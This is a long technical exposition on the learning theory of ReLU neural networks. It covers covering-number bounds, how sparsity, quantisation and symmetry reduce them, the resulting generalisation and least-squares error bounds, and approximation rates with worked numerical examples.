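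With step functions, the outputs of a layer are constant within each region, so the next layer depends only on its own parameters. Each parameter is therefore counted once, and the count does not depend on depth. With activation functions of degree 2 or more, the degree of the polynomials can grow exponentially with depth, and its logarithm contributes another factor of L. It is unknown whether networks with these activations reach the order PL². Bit extraction cannot settle the question, because its limit applies to these networks too.

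For regression the size of the output matters, but one can restore a finite cover by cutting the outputs off at −1 and 1. With unlimited weights and distance measured by the root-mean-square difference, Ou and Bölcskei prove that the entropy is at most a constant times

W²L² log(WL) log(1/ε).

With bounded weights, the coefficient of log(1/ε) is only W²L. Without a weight bound, the coefficient in the upper bound is W²L², so in a deep network the upper bound increases faster as ε shrinks.

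The product of parameter count and depth also appears in an approach that uses neither rounding nor the VC dimension. *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (Zhang and Kileel, 2023) considers the list of outputs that a network gives on the training inputs. As the P parameters vary, this list traces out a surface of dimension at most P. Zhang and Kileel bound the surface's covering number by bounding the number of separate pieces in its intersection with a plane. For polynomials and their ratios, the bound on the number of pieces depends on the degree, which grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the logarithm of the degree contributes a factor of L. They then approximate the ReLU by ratios of polynomials. For bounded weights and realistic sample sizes, they get a complexity of order W²L² log(WLB), comparable to the bound from the VC dimension.

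### How much sparsity and quantisation save

Since P and L cannot be removed for the full class, a substantially smaller count requires a smaller class. If at most s parameters are non-zero, the upper bound of Ou and Bölcskei has s in place of W²L whenever s is smaller. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for wide and deep networks, because a network with s non-zero parameters can contain a fully connected one of width about √(s/L). For example, 250,000 non-zero parameters over 100 layers are enough for a fully connected network of width 50. The lower bound is weaker only in that this smaller width replaces W inside the logarithm. The saving is therefore roughly proportional to the share of parameters that are zero, and a better cover would not increase it by much.

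Quantised weights, which take only a fixed set of values, reduce the number of bits per parameter instead. Ou and Bölcskei consider weights with about a binary digits before the point and b after it. Up to constants, the entropy for wide and deep networks is

W²L × min{ a + b, log( (W+1)^L 2^(aL) / ε ) }.

When ε is large, the second term is smaller, and the quantised networks need a cover of about the same size as networks with real-valued weights. When ε is small, the count reaches W²L(a + b) and stops growing.

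At ε = 0.01, the example network needs 34 bits per parameter, so storing its weights in 32 bits reduces the count by only 6%. Storing them in 8 bits divides the count by 4.25. The eight-layer version needs 59 bits per parameter, so 8-bit weights divide its count by 7.4. Quantisation thus reduces the count more in deeper networks, but the quantised networks may no longer approximate every function in the original class.

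Sparsity and quantisation can also be combined. Suppose that at most 1,000 of the example network's 9,089 parameters are non-zero and that each parameter has 256 possible values, including zero. Recording the positions takes about 4,500 bits, and recording the values takes 8,000.

| Example network at ε = 0.01 | Metric entropy at most, about | Share of the full count |
|---|---|---|
| Any weights in [−1, 1] | 309,000 bits | 100% |
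| At most 1,000 non-zero parameters | 47,000 bits | 15% |
| 256 possible values per parameter | 72,700 bits | 24% |
| Both restrictions | 12,500 bits | 4% |

### How much symmetry saves

Merging networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units reduces the count without losing any functions. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) keeps only the networks whose biases are in descending order within each hidden layer, since every other network is a reordering of one of these. The resulting bound on the covering number has the factorial of each hidden width in its denominator. For a single hidden layer of 128 units, this factor is 128!, or about 10^215.

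However, the entropy is a logarithm, and the logarithm of 128! is only 716 bits. With 10 inputs and ε = 0.01, a direct count for such a network gives about 35,000 bits, so the saving is 2%. For the example network, it is 0.3%. Shen acknowledges that the improved bounds still grow with the number of parameters and can be too large to be informative for very large networks.

ReLU networks have another symmetry. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. One parameter per hidden unit is therefore redundant. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) uses this to reduce the power of 1/ε in the covering-number bound from P to P − H, where H is the number of hidden units. The bound keeps in its denominator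 the factorials that come from reordering hidden units.

For the example network, H is 192 and the exponent falls from 9,089 to 8,897, a reduction of 2.1%. In a deep network of constant width, the reduction is about 1/(W+1), so it becomes negligible as networks get wider. It is largest for shallow networks with few inputs, at about a third for one hidden layer and one input. The looser constants in the proof can outweigh this reduction. At ε = 0.01, the bound of Deng and colleagues gives about 342,000 bits for the example network, compared with 309,000 from direct counting.

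Deng and colleagues prove that, under a strong smoothness condition, reordering and positive rescaling are the only transformations of the whole parameter space that leave every function unchanged. Individual networks can have more redundancy. For example, if a unit is off for every allowed input, its outgoing weights have no effect. Such special cases do not lower the exponent for the whole class.

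For any fixed architecture with at least two units in each hidden layer, Deng and colleagues show that the covering number is at least a constant times (1/ε)^(P−H). This result applies to the four-layer example network, which is too shallow for the lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei. The lower bound on the VC dimension could not have been used instead, because it does not imply a lower bound on covering numbers as ε shrinks. For the example network, each tenfold reduction in ε eventually multiplies the size of the smallest cover by about 10^8,897. The constant may be extremely small, so this growth rate does not determine the entropy at a moderate accuracy such as 0.01.

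## From the count to an error bound

The metric entropy log N(ε) gives two kinds of error bound. For a bounded loss that changes little when the prediction changes little, the generalisation gap is at most of order √(log N(ε)/n). For squared loss, there is also a bound on the excess risk that includes the term log N(ε)/n.

### Covering the class

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most ε when the prediction changes by ε, as absolute error does. As in the earlier example of constant predictions, the finite-class bound applies to the N(ε) members of a cover, and moving from any other network to the nearest member changes the expected loss and the training loss by at most ε each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class therefore satisfies

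|R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≤ 2ε + √( log(2N(ε)/δ) / (2n) ).

For squared error between numbers in [0, 1], the rounding term is 4ε instead of 2ε, because squared error can change twice as fast as the prediction.

When amplification through the layers dominates the entropy, the square root is of order

WL √( log((W+1)B) / n ).

The bound on the generalisation gap then grows roughly in proportion to both width and depth, and the weight bound B has little effect on it. Halving the bound on the gap requires four times as many examples.

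At ε = 0.01 the example network has an entropy of at most 309,026 bits, or 214,200 nats. If we ignore the rounding term and the confidence level δ, a gap below 0.1 requires

n = 214,200 / (2 × 0.1²) = 10.7 million

examples, or nearly 1,200 per parameter. Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb was ten per weight. Rounding at ε = 0.01 uses up 0.02 of the permitted 0.1 and raises the requirement to 16.7 million. A finer cover is better here: at ε = 0.001 the entropy is 12% larger, but the rounding term is only 0.002, and 12.5 million examples are enough. The confidence level hardly matters, since δ = 0.05 adds less than 4 to an entropy of more than 200,000.

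The same calculation for the other networks, again without the rounding and confidence terms, gives the following.

| Network at ε = 0.01 | Metric entropy at most | Examples for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Example network | 309,000 bits | 10.7 million |
| Width 128 | 1,313,000 bits | 45.5 million |
| Depth 8 | 1,518,000 bits | 52.6 million |
| Weights in [−10, 10] | 430,000 bits | 14.9 million |
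| 256 possible values per parameter | 72,700 bits | 2.5 million |
| At most 1,000 non-zero parameters | 47,000 bits | 1.6 million |
| 256 values and at most 1,000 non-zero | 12,500 bits | 430,000 |

Bounding the estimation error takes hardly more data than bounding the gap. The best network in the class does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it without a union bound. With 10.7 million examples, that network's training loss and expected loss differ by less than 0.0005 with 95% probability.

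De Ryck and Mishra (2022), in *Generic bounds on the approximation error for physics-informed (and) operator learning*, prove a bound of this kind for any architecture with P parameters in [−B, B]. They assume that the squared training and expected errors are at most c and change by at most Λ times the largest change in any parameter. On average over samples, the expected squared error then exceeds the training error by at most

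√( 2c²(P+1) log(BΛ√n) / n ).

The proof covers the parameters instead of the functions, and Λ accounts for the amplification. For networks with the smooth activation tanh, log Λ is of order L log(dBW), so depth again enters through both P and the logarithm. For the example network with targets and outputs in [0, 1], Λ is at most about 143 million, twice the factor from the perturbation lemma. A gap of 0.1 then requires about 50 million examples. Most of the increase from 10.7 million comes from the constant, which is 2 here and 1/2 in the finite-class bound.

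### Chaining

A union bound over a single cover is looser than necessary because it treats the networks' losses as unrelated, even when two networks differ by only 0.01 everywhere and so have nearly the same gap. Chaining uses a sequence of covers with accuracies 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It reaches each network through a series of corrections, each from the network's nearest neighbour in one cover to its nearest neighbour in the next.

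At accuracy ε there are at most N(ε)² possible corrections, each no larger than 3ε. Hoeffding's inequality scales with the range of the quantities it averages, so these corrections contribute only about ε√(log N(ε)/n). Adding up the levels gives Dudley's integral,

(constant/√n) × ∫₀¹ √(log N(ε)) dε.

The fine covers have many members but carry little weight, and no separate rounding term remains.

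The improvement depends on how fast the entropy grows as ε shrinks. For example, the functions on [0, 1] with values in [−1, 1] and slope at most 1 have entropy of order 1/ε, as Ou and Bölcskei recall. With a single cover, balancing ε against √(1/(εn)) gives a gap of order n^(−1/3). Chaining improves this to n^(−1/2) because the integral of 1/√ε from 0 to 1 is finite.

For networks with bounded weights, the entropy grows only like P(A + log(1/ε)), where A is of order L log((W+1)B). A single cover with ε = 1/√n gives a gap of order √(P(A + log n)/n). Chaining removes the log n but not A, through which depth enters the bound a second time. In the example network, chaining reduces the bits per parameter by 16%, from 34 at ε = 0.01 to an effective 28.5. However, textbook versions of Dudley's chaining bound multiply the integral by a constant of about ten, which raises the required number of examples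 about a hundredfold, so the single cover requires fewer examples here.

### Why the square root disappears for squared loss

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, but an average fluctuates less when the quantity being averaged has a small variance. Over 10,000 examples, the observed frequency of an event with probability 1/2 typically fluctuates by about 0.005, and that of an event with probability 0.001 by about 0.0003. Similarly, under squared loss, the difference between a predictor's loss and the best predictor's loss has a small variance when the two predictors are close.

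Suppose that each label is y = f\*(x) + σξ, where the noise ξ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of x. The best predictor is f\*. Write u for the difference f(x) − f\*(x). On one example, the loss of f exceeds that of f\* by

(u − σξ)² − (σξ)² = u² − 2σξu.

The mean of this quantity is E[u²], which is the excess risk of f. Its variance is at most E[u⁴] + 4σ²E[u²]. If f and f\* take values between −F and F, then u² is at most 4F², and the variance is at most

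4(F² + σ²) E[u²].

So the variance of the excess loss is at most a fixed multiple of its mean. When a network has small excess risk, the difference between its loss and that of f\* varies little from one example to the next, because both make nearly the same errors on the same noisy labels.

Write m for the excess risk of a network. Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that uses the variance, limits the fluctuation over all N members of a cover to about

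√( 8(F²+σ²) m log N / n ) ≤ m/2 + 4(F²+σ²) log N / n,

apart from a smaller term of order log N/n. Suppose that f\* belongs to the class. The network with the lowest training loss does at least as well as f\* on the sample, so its excess risk m cannot be larger than the fluctuation. Moving m/2 to the other side gives

m ≤ 8(F²+σ²) log N / n.

The square root has disappeared because the fluctuation shrinks together with the excess risk.

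The generalisation gap still falls only like 1/√n, because even the training loss of f\* is an average of n noisy squares and fluctuates by that order. These fluctuations cancel when one compares two predictors on the same sample, so the faster rate applies only to the excess risk.

### Two theorems for least squares

In practice f\* is rarely in the class and training rarely finds the exact minimum. An oracle inequality allows for both by comparing the trained network with the best network in the class, which only an "oracle" that knew f\* could identify.

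Theorem 4.1 of Ou and Bölcskei assumes Gaussian noise and a class in which some network has a root-mean-square distance of at most ε from f\*. The training loss must come within ε² of the lowest one in the class. If all the networks and f\* take values between −F and F, the expected excess risk is at most

C (1 + σ² + F²) ( ε² + (log₂ N(ε²) + 1)/n ), for ε below 1/2.

The first ε² covers the squared approximation error, the optimisation error and the rounding. The cover needs accuracy ε² because the excess risk is a squared distance. This costs little, since squaring ε only doubles log(1/ε) inside the entropy. For fully connected networks with bounded weights, the complexity term is of order

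( W²L² log((W+1)B) + W²L log(1/ε) ) / n.

Their appendix separates the sources of error. Write a for the distance from f\* to the class, κ for the limit on the optimisation error, and ε for the accuracy of the cover alone. The expected excess risk is then at most

16(a² + κ) + 64(σ + ε)ε + 800(σ + σ² + F²)(log₂ N(ε) + 1)/n.

Schmidt-Hieber had proved the inequality on which much of this argument rests. His Theorem 2 concerns the same sparse networks as his entropy bound, with at most s non-zero parameters, and assumes outputs of size at most F and Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Let Δ be the expected optimisation error and a the largest difference between f\* and the network that approximates it best. For any t in (0, 1], the expected excess risk lies between

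(1−t)² Δ − τ and (1+t)² (a² + Δ) + τ,

where, with L counting affine maps,

τ = Cₜ F² (s+1) log( n d (s+1)^(L−1) ) / n.

The constant Cₜ depends only on t. A small t brings the factor in front of the approximation error close to 1 but increases Cₜ.

The lower bound shows that the excess risk must be large, whatever the sample size, if the final training loss is on average far above the lowest in the class. The optimisation error Δ is therefore not an artefact of the proof. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open how quickly Δ falls with n for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

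### Scaling and constants

Reducing the target error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a hundred times as many examples under the covering bound but only about ten times as many under the least-squares bound. Whether this faster rate helps at a given sample size depends on the constants, which are large.

This calculation assumes that the example network's outputs are clipped to [0, 1], σ = 1, f\* is in the class and optimisation is perfect. Schmidt-Hieber states a version of his inequality for general classes with explicit constants. At the best choice of t, its complexity term is about 72 log N(ε)/n and its rounding term is 128ε. This bound requires about 200 million examples for an excess risk of 0.1, and the explicit bound of Ou and Bölcskei requires about 9.6 billion. Yet always predicting 0.5 needs no data and has an excess risk of at most 0.25, since f\* also lies in [0, 1].

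If we ignore the difference in noise and the small changes in entropy, the least-squares bound needs fewer examples than the covering bound only when the target error t is below 1/144, or about 0.007, because only then is 72 log N/t smaller than log N/(2t²). At that error, the covering bound already requires more than two billion examples. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to minimise his constants, so the threshold partly reflects how he wrote the proof. The faster rate is useful mainly for deciding how network size should change with sample size, and much less useful for predicting a particular network's error.

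### What the bounds assume

Both arguments hold only if the examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will later be used. Copies of an example increase n without adding information. If 10.7 million rows consist of 1.07 million distinct examples, each repeated ten times, the bound of 0.1 for the example network becomes 0.32. Slightly altered copies of the same image, or successive readings from one sensor, cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

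The losses must also have a known limit. Otherwise a network could be accurate everywhere except in a region with probability 1/(10n), where its error is enormous. About nine in ten training sets would contain no point from that region, so the training loss would usually miss the error, while the expected loss could be arbitrarily large. Bounded weights limit the outputs, but this limit is too large to be of much use. The example network can output 2,621,440 even with zero biases, and the factor F² would then be about 7 trillion. The limit can be worse for physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation. De Ryck and Mishra note that the known upper limits on these networks' losses often grow exponentially with depth.

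Clipping the outputs solves this for ordinary regression. De Ryck and Mishra (2022), in *Error Analysis for Deep Neural Network Approximations of Parametric Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, point out that the clipping function is a small ReLU network, so a clipped network is still a ReLU network. For the interval [0, 1] the function is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which takes one extra hidden layer with two units. Clipping never moves two outputs further apart, so clipping the members of the old cover gives a cover of the clipped networks with the same radius. If the values of f\* lie in the interval, clipping also cannot increase a network's distance from f\*.

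Labels with Gaussian noise are unbounded, so the covering bound does not apply to their squared loss. The least-squares theorems handle such noise directly but require its tails to be light. The proof must bound the correlation between the noise and each of the N functions in the cover. For Gaussian noise, the largest squared correlation is of order log N. If we know only that the noise has finite variance, the same union argument gives N in place of log N, and the bound becomes useless. Least squares is itself sensitive to heavy tails, since one very wrong label can dominate the training loss. Schmidt-Hieber remarks that his proof extends easily to other noise distributions, but the resulting bound depends on their tails.

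Finally, the class must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Suppose someone trains a network on 10,000 examples and then declares that the class contains only this network. With N = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula would give a gap of at most 0.014, even if the network had memorised its training set. De Ryck and Mishra suggest inserting the trained network's depth, width and largest weight into their bound. The largest weight depends on the data, so strictly the theorem for a fixed interval does not cover this use. This can be fixed by listing the possible weight bounds in advance, say 1, 2, 4 and so on, and applying a union bound over the list, which barely loosens the result. Twenty candidates add log 20, about 3, to the example network's entropy of 214,200. Trying a thousand architectures on the same data would add about 7, provided the entropy is that of the largest candidate.

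### Classification and margins

For classification, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A cover does not control this loss, because moving an output from 0.001 to −0.001 can change the loss from 0 to 1. One way to avoid this is to quantise the weights, so that the finite-class bound applies directly to the error rate. With 256 possible values per parameter, the example network has an entropy of 50,400 nats and again needs 2.5 million examples for a gap of 0.1.

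If the labels contain no noise and the trained network makes no training errors, far fewer examples are enough. A network with an error rate above t classifies n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1−t)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nt). By the union bound over K networks, with probability at least 1 − δ every network without training errors has an error rate of at most

log(K/δ) / n.

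For the example network, an error rate of 0.1 now requires about 504,000 examples, a fifth of the previous number.

Label noise can bring back the square root. If the two labels are −1 and 1, and v(x) is the average label at the input x, then the best classifier predicts the sign of v(x). A classifier that disagrees with it at x has an error probability there that is higher by |v(x)|. Where v(x) is close to 0, the label is almost a coin toss. Two classifiers may disagree on many such inputs and still have almost the same error rate, so the difference between their errors on a random example has a large variance and a tiny mean.

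The hard-margin condition excludes this case by requiring |v(x)| ≥ γ at every input, for some fixed γ > 0. With γ = 0.2, for instance, the more likely label must have a probability of at least 60% everywhere. Disagreeing with the best classifier at an input then raises the expected error there by at least γ, so the probability of disagreement is at most the excess error divided by γ. That probability also bounds the variance of the excess loss, so the variance is again at most a multiple of the mean. If the class contains the best classifier, the excess error is therefore of order log K/(γn).

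Tsybakov's low-noise condition is weaker. It allows |v(x)| to fall below any level h, but only with a probability of at most a constant times h^q. The excess error is then of order

(log K / n)^((q+1)/(q+2)).

The exponent is 1/2 when q is 0, 2/3 when q is 1, and close to 1 when q is large. The condition imposes no restriction when q is 0.

Networks are usually trained on a smoother loss than the classification error. If a network f is fitted to the labels −1 and 1 by least squares, its target is v. It can give the wrong sign at x only if |f(x) − v(x)| ≥ |v(x)|. Without a margin condition, the excess classification error is at most the square root of the excess squared risk. Under the hard-margin condition, it is at most the excess squared risk divided by γ, so the faster rate for least squares also holds for classification.

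A hard margin can give much faster rates still, because any network that differs from v by less than γ everywhere makes the same decisions as the best classifier. Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly and that f and v have limited slopes. If f has the wrong sign at one point, it differs from v by at least γ/2 on a small cube next to that point, which adds at least a fixed amount to the squared error. Once the squared error is below this amount, f has the right sign everywhere and the excess classification error is zero. For a fixed class that approximates v well enough, the probability that the squared error is not below this amount falls exponentially with n.

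However, the threshold can be extremely small. With all weights in [−1, 1], the output of the example network can change by up to 2.6 million times the change in its inputs. For γ = 0.5, and ignoring the slope of v, the ten-dimensional cube has sides of about 10^(−7), and the squared error would have to fall below about 4 × 10^(−72). The exponential rate is therefore of no practical use for this class unless a further restriction keeps the trained network's slopes moderate.

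## How approximation error falls as the network grows

A larger class of networks has a larger complexity term but usually comes closer to the target f\*. How much closer depends on how smooth the target is and how many inputs it has. Below, each input lies between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest difference between the target and the network over all inputs, so under squared loss the approximation error is at most ε².

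The parameter β measures how smooth the target is. When β = 1, the target is Lipschitz with constant at most 1. When β is a larger whole number, the target's derivatives up to order β are all at most 1 in absolute value.

### Squaring a number with a sawtooth

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so it needs many short linear pieces to approximate a curve closely. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how a deep network can produce these pieces with few parameters, starting with the function x² on [0, 1].

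The building block is a single tooth, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second:

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

Because g maps each half of [0, 1] onto the whole interval, applying it twice gives two teeth, and applying it j times gives a sawtooth gⱼ with 2^(j−1) equal teeth. Each application requires one more hidden layer.

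Now let fₘ be the function that equals x² at every multiple of 2^(−m) and is straight in between. A straight line joining two points of the parabola a distance h apart lies h²/4 above the curve at the midpoint, and this is true anywhere on the parabola. Halving all the intervals therefore lowers the approximation by the same amount at every new midpoint. The correction is a sawtooth:

fₘ₋₁(x) − fₘ(x) = gₘ(x) / 4^m.

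Since f₀(x) = x, adding up the corrections gives

fₘ(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4^m.

The remaining error is at most h²/4 with h = 2^(−m), which is 2^(−2m−2). For x = 0.3 and m = 5, the sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.09023 instead of 0.09. The error is 0.00023, just under the bound of 0.00024.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, build this network with five units per hidden layer, of which three compute the next tooth, one carries x forward and one keeps the running total. With ten hidden layers it has 286 parameters and an error of at most 0.00000024. A network with a single hidden layer needs 1,024 units, one for each straight piece, to produce the same function, which brings it to 3,073 parameters. Dividing the error by four takes one more layer in the deep network but twice as many units in the shallow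 one.

Yarotsky also proved that some such advantage is unavoidable. With L affine maps, approximating any curved function with continuous second derivatives takes at least about ε^(−1/(2(L−1))) units. For L = 4, as in the example network, the bound is only ε^(−1/6), so a fixed depth of four limits the approximation rate only for extremely smooth targets, with β above 6d.

Networks with smooth activation functions do not need the depth. Jiao and colleagues describe a network with two tanh units that approximates x² by taking a second difference of tanh over a very small step, which isolates the quadratic term of its Taylor series. Its accuracy depends on large weights, of order 1/ε², which is one reason the constant-depth construction of Liu and colleagues has such a large weight bound.

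### From squares to smooth functions

Because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, three squaring networks side by side can approximately multiply two numbers, after rescaling so that every number to be squared lies in [0, 1]. If one factor is 0, two of the squares cancel and the third is the square of 0, so the output is exactly 0.

Yarotsky then places a grid with k divisions per side on the d-dimensional cube. Around each grid point he puts a weighting function that equals 1 near the point and 0 beyond the neighbouring points. These functions add up to 1 everywhere, and at most 2^d of them are non-zero at any input. At each grid point he also takes the target's Taylor polynomial of degree β − 1, which is accurate nearby. The sum of the polynomials, each multiplied by its weighting function, differs from the target by at most

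(2^d d^β / β!) k^(−β).

Every term in this sum is a product of at most d + β − 1 simple factors, so a small network can compute it using the approximate multiplication. Without the exact zeros, small errors from all the distant grid points would accumulate.

To reach accuracy ε, the number of divisions k must be of order ε^(−1/β), which gives about ε^(−d/β) grid points. Each needs a fixed number of subnetworks of size log(1/ε). The whole network therefore has depth of order log(1/ε) and

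P of order ε^(−d/β) log(1/ε).

For a target with two inputs, β = 3 and ε = 0.01, Yarotsky's formula gives k = 11, so the grid has 12² = 144 points. A quadratic polynomial in two variables has six terms, which makes 864 products, each with up to three multiplications. Ten hidden layers per squaring network are accurate enough. At 286 parameters per square and three squares per multiplication, the total is about 2.2 million parameters, not counting the connections between these parts. The network is about 35 layers deep, and its largest weights are around 50. For ε = 0.001, the same calculation gives k = 23 and about 10.8 million parameters. Reducing the error tenfold therefore requires about five times as many parameters, close to the factor of 4.6 expected from the ε^(−2/3) rate.

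The count of 2.2 million includes only the connections that the construction uses. A fully connected network wide enough to hold all 864 subnetworks side by side would have about 13,000 units per layer and more than 5 billion parameters, almost all of them zero. Schmidt-Hieber therefore counts non-zero parameters in his theorems. A network about 20 units wide could instead compute the products one after another, but it would be nearly 30,000 layers deep.

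### Faster rates from very deep networks

In the grid construction, each number describing the target is stored in its own weight. Very deep networks can store much more in each weight, and their error falls faster. Yarotsky proved in 2018 that, for Lipschitz targets, networks whose depth grows in proportion to their parameter count reach an error of order P^(−2/d). *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov--Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) restates this theorem and extends it to larger cubes. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* that a width of 2d + 10 is enough, with an error of order L^(−2/d).

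When width and depth both grow, the order is

(W²L² log W)^(−1/d).

Shen, Yang and Zhang proved this rate in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) and showed that it is optimal in width and in depth separately. Since P is of order W²L, the error depends on PL log W, nearly the same product of parameter count and depth as in the VC dimension.

| How the network grows | Error for Lipschitz targets, in order | Parameters needed for error ε, in order |
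|---|---|---|
| One stored value per parameter | P^(−1/d) | ε^(−d) |
| Fixed depth, growing width | (W² log W)^(−1/d) | ε^(−d) / log(1/ε) |
| Fixed width, growing depth | L^(−2/d) | ε^(−d/2) |

A target with one input and slope at most 1 shows where the gain comes from. The construction divides [0, 1] into 10,000 intervals of length h = 0.0001 and rounds the target's value at each division point down to a multiple of h. It then groups the intervals into 100 blocks of 100. Neighbouring rounded values differ by −h, 0 or h, so the network stores three weights for each block: the starting value, one whose binary digits mark the steps up, and one whose digits mark the steps down. Early layers find the block that contains the input. Later layers read the digits by bit extraction, as in the lower bound on the VC dimension, and sum the steps as far as the input's position.

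So 300 stored numbers replace 10,000. In general, L blocks of L steps give L² intervals and an error of order 1/L², using on the order of L parameters and L layers.

A smaller reduction in parameters is possible without great depth. In Yarotsky's earlier paper, a network with five affine maps roughly approximates a one-dimensional Lipschitz target, then adds the fine detail within each interval. Rounding limits the number of shapes this detail can take, so the network builds each shape once and connects every interval to the right one. This reduces the number of parameters from order 1/ε to order 1/(ε log(1/ε)), but the connections depend on the target. Shen, Yang and Zhang later obtained the same order with one fixed pattern of connections and a depth of 31.

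These constructions show that good weights exist, but not that training finds them. A weight that stores 100 binary digits does not fit in a 32-bit number. The stored digits can also jump when the target changes slightly, because a value may cross a rounding threshold. Yarotsky points out that if the weights must vary continuously with the target, the network needs at least about ε^(−d/β) of them, whatever its depth. The Taylor coefficients in the grid construction vary continuously, so the construction is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible under this condition. For Lipschitz targets, the much smaller count of ε^(−d/2) requires weights that vary discontinuously with the target.

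For smoother targets, the corresponding rate is (WL)^(−2β/d), up to logarithms, but its constants can be very large. Jiao and colleagues state a version in which the factor in front of the error grows only polynomially with d, but the width still contains a factor of 3^d. For a Lipschitz target with ten inputs, the narrowest network their theorem covers is 67 million units wide. At that width and the smallest depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 60, although the target lies between −1 and 1.

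### Why the weights can stay within [−1, 1]

A fast approximation rate is of little use if it requires huge weights, because log B is multiplied by L in the covering bound. In earlier constructions with independent width and depth, the weights grew at least exponentially with depth, because reading digits far down a stored number requires magnifying it. Ou and colleagues refined bit extraction for targets with one input so that the weights grow only as a power of the width.

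Such weights can be brought down to 1 at little cost. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units makes it possible to shrink all the weights, adjust the biases to match and restore the scale at the end. If the original weights were at most B, shrinking them in L layers makes the output smaller by a factor of B^L. Each extra layer of W units with weights of 1 can enlarge the signal by a factor of W/2, as in the lower bound on the entropy. Restoring the scale therefore takes about

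L log B / log(W/2)

extra layers. If B is a power of W, this is a fixed multiple of L, and the order of the error does not change. If B were 2^L, it would be of order L²/log W, and the extra layers would cancel the gain from depth.

Ou and colleagues obtained the result that Ou and Bölcskei use for regression: for all widths and depths above some constant, networks with weights in [−1, 1] approximate every Lipschitz function on [0, 1] to within a constant times

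1 / (W²L² log W).

They say that the results extend readily to several inputs, but give the proof for one.

### The covering bound as a limit on approximation

A class of networks can come close to many very different targets only if it contains many different networks. The covering bound used so far to bound the generalisation gap therefore also limits how well the class can approximate.

Suppose that every target has a network within ε of it. Ou and Bölcskei conclude, by the same argument that limited network compression, that the covering number of the networks at accuracy ε is at least that of the targets at accuracy 4ε. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) give a version with a very short proof in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*. Take M targets, every two of which are more than 3ε apart, and choose a network within ε of each. The class then contains at least M networks,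 every two of which are more than ε apart.

For Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], the entropy at accuracy 4ε is at least C₂/ε for some constant C₂, provided ε is below 1/8. The entropy of the networks with weights in [−1, 1] is at most C₁W²L log((W+1)^L/ε), where C₁ = 30 will do. Putting the two together gives

C₂/ε ≤ C₁W²L² log(W+1) + C₁W²L log(1/ε).

If the first term on the right is the larger, then 1/ε is at most (2C₁/C₂) W²L² log(W+1). If the second is the larger, 1/ε is at most a constant times W²L log(1/ε). A number can exceed its own logarithm by a factor of W²L only if it is not much greater than W²L log(WL), and this is again at most a constant times W²L² log(W+1). In both cases

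ε ≥ c / (W²L² log(W+1))

for some constant c > 0. This matches the error that Ou and colleagues achieve, so in one dimension the order of the best possible error is known exactly.

An earlier lower bound based on the VC dimension had log W + log L in place of log W, which left open whether a cleverer construction could do better in very deep networks. For weights in [−1, 1] it cannot. (The older bound remains useful because it also covers unlimited weights.)

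Achour and colleagues show that for targets of smoothness β, a ReLU network must be almost as large to make the average error small as to make the error small everywhere on the cube. Even with weights of any size, the average error on the worst target is at least of order (PL)^(−β/d), up to logarithms, and the same bound holds for the largest error. For some other classes, such as functions that increase in every input, the rate does depend on how one measures the error.

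### The curse of dimension

In all these rates, the number of inputs d divides the exponent. For a Lipschitz target with one input, doubling the depth of a narrow network divides the error by about four. With ten inputs, it lowers the error by only 13%, and halving the error requires 32 times the depth. The network size needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the curse of dimension.

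The cause is the number of different targets. A function of smoothness β can have a bump of height ε and width about ε^(1/β), up to constants. About ε^(−d/β) such bumps fit in the d-dimensional cube, and each can point up or down independently. The entropy of the targets is therefore at least of order ε^(−d/β), and a class that approximates all of them must have entropy of at least that order.

The example network shows how restrictive this is. Divide the ten-dimensional cube into 4^10 = 1,048,576 small cubes with sides of 0.25, and put a pyramid of height 0.125 in each, pointing up or down. All the resulting functions are Lipschitz, and any two differ by 0.25 somewhere. If the example network could approximate all of them to within some ε below 1/12, its class would have an entropy of at least 1,048,576 bits at accuracy ε/2. Counting the rounded networks directly gives at most about 291,000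 bits for ε close to 1/12. So for at least one of these functions, the best network in the class has an error of at least 0.083, compared with 0.125 for predicting 0 everywhere.

With one input instead of ten, the same calculation rules out only errors below 0.0000008.

The constructions need far more parameters than this lower limit. With ten inputs, β = 3 and ε = 0.01, Yarotsky's grid has 325 divisions per side and about 10^25 points. The count is far larger for images. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) considers pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. Each picture gives the network 150,528 inputs, and for β = 2 and ε = 0.1 the formula ε^(−d/β) gives 10^75,264 parameters.

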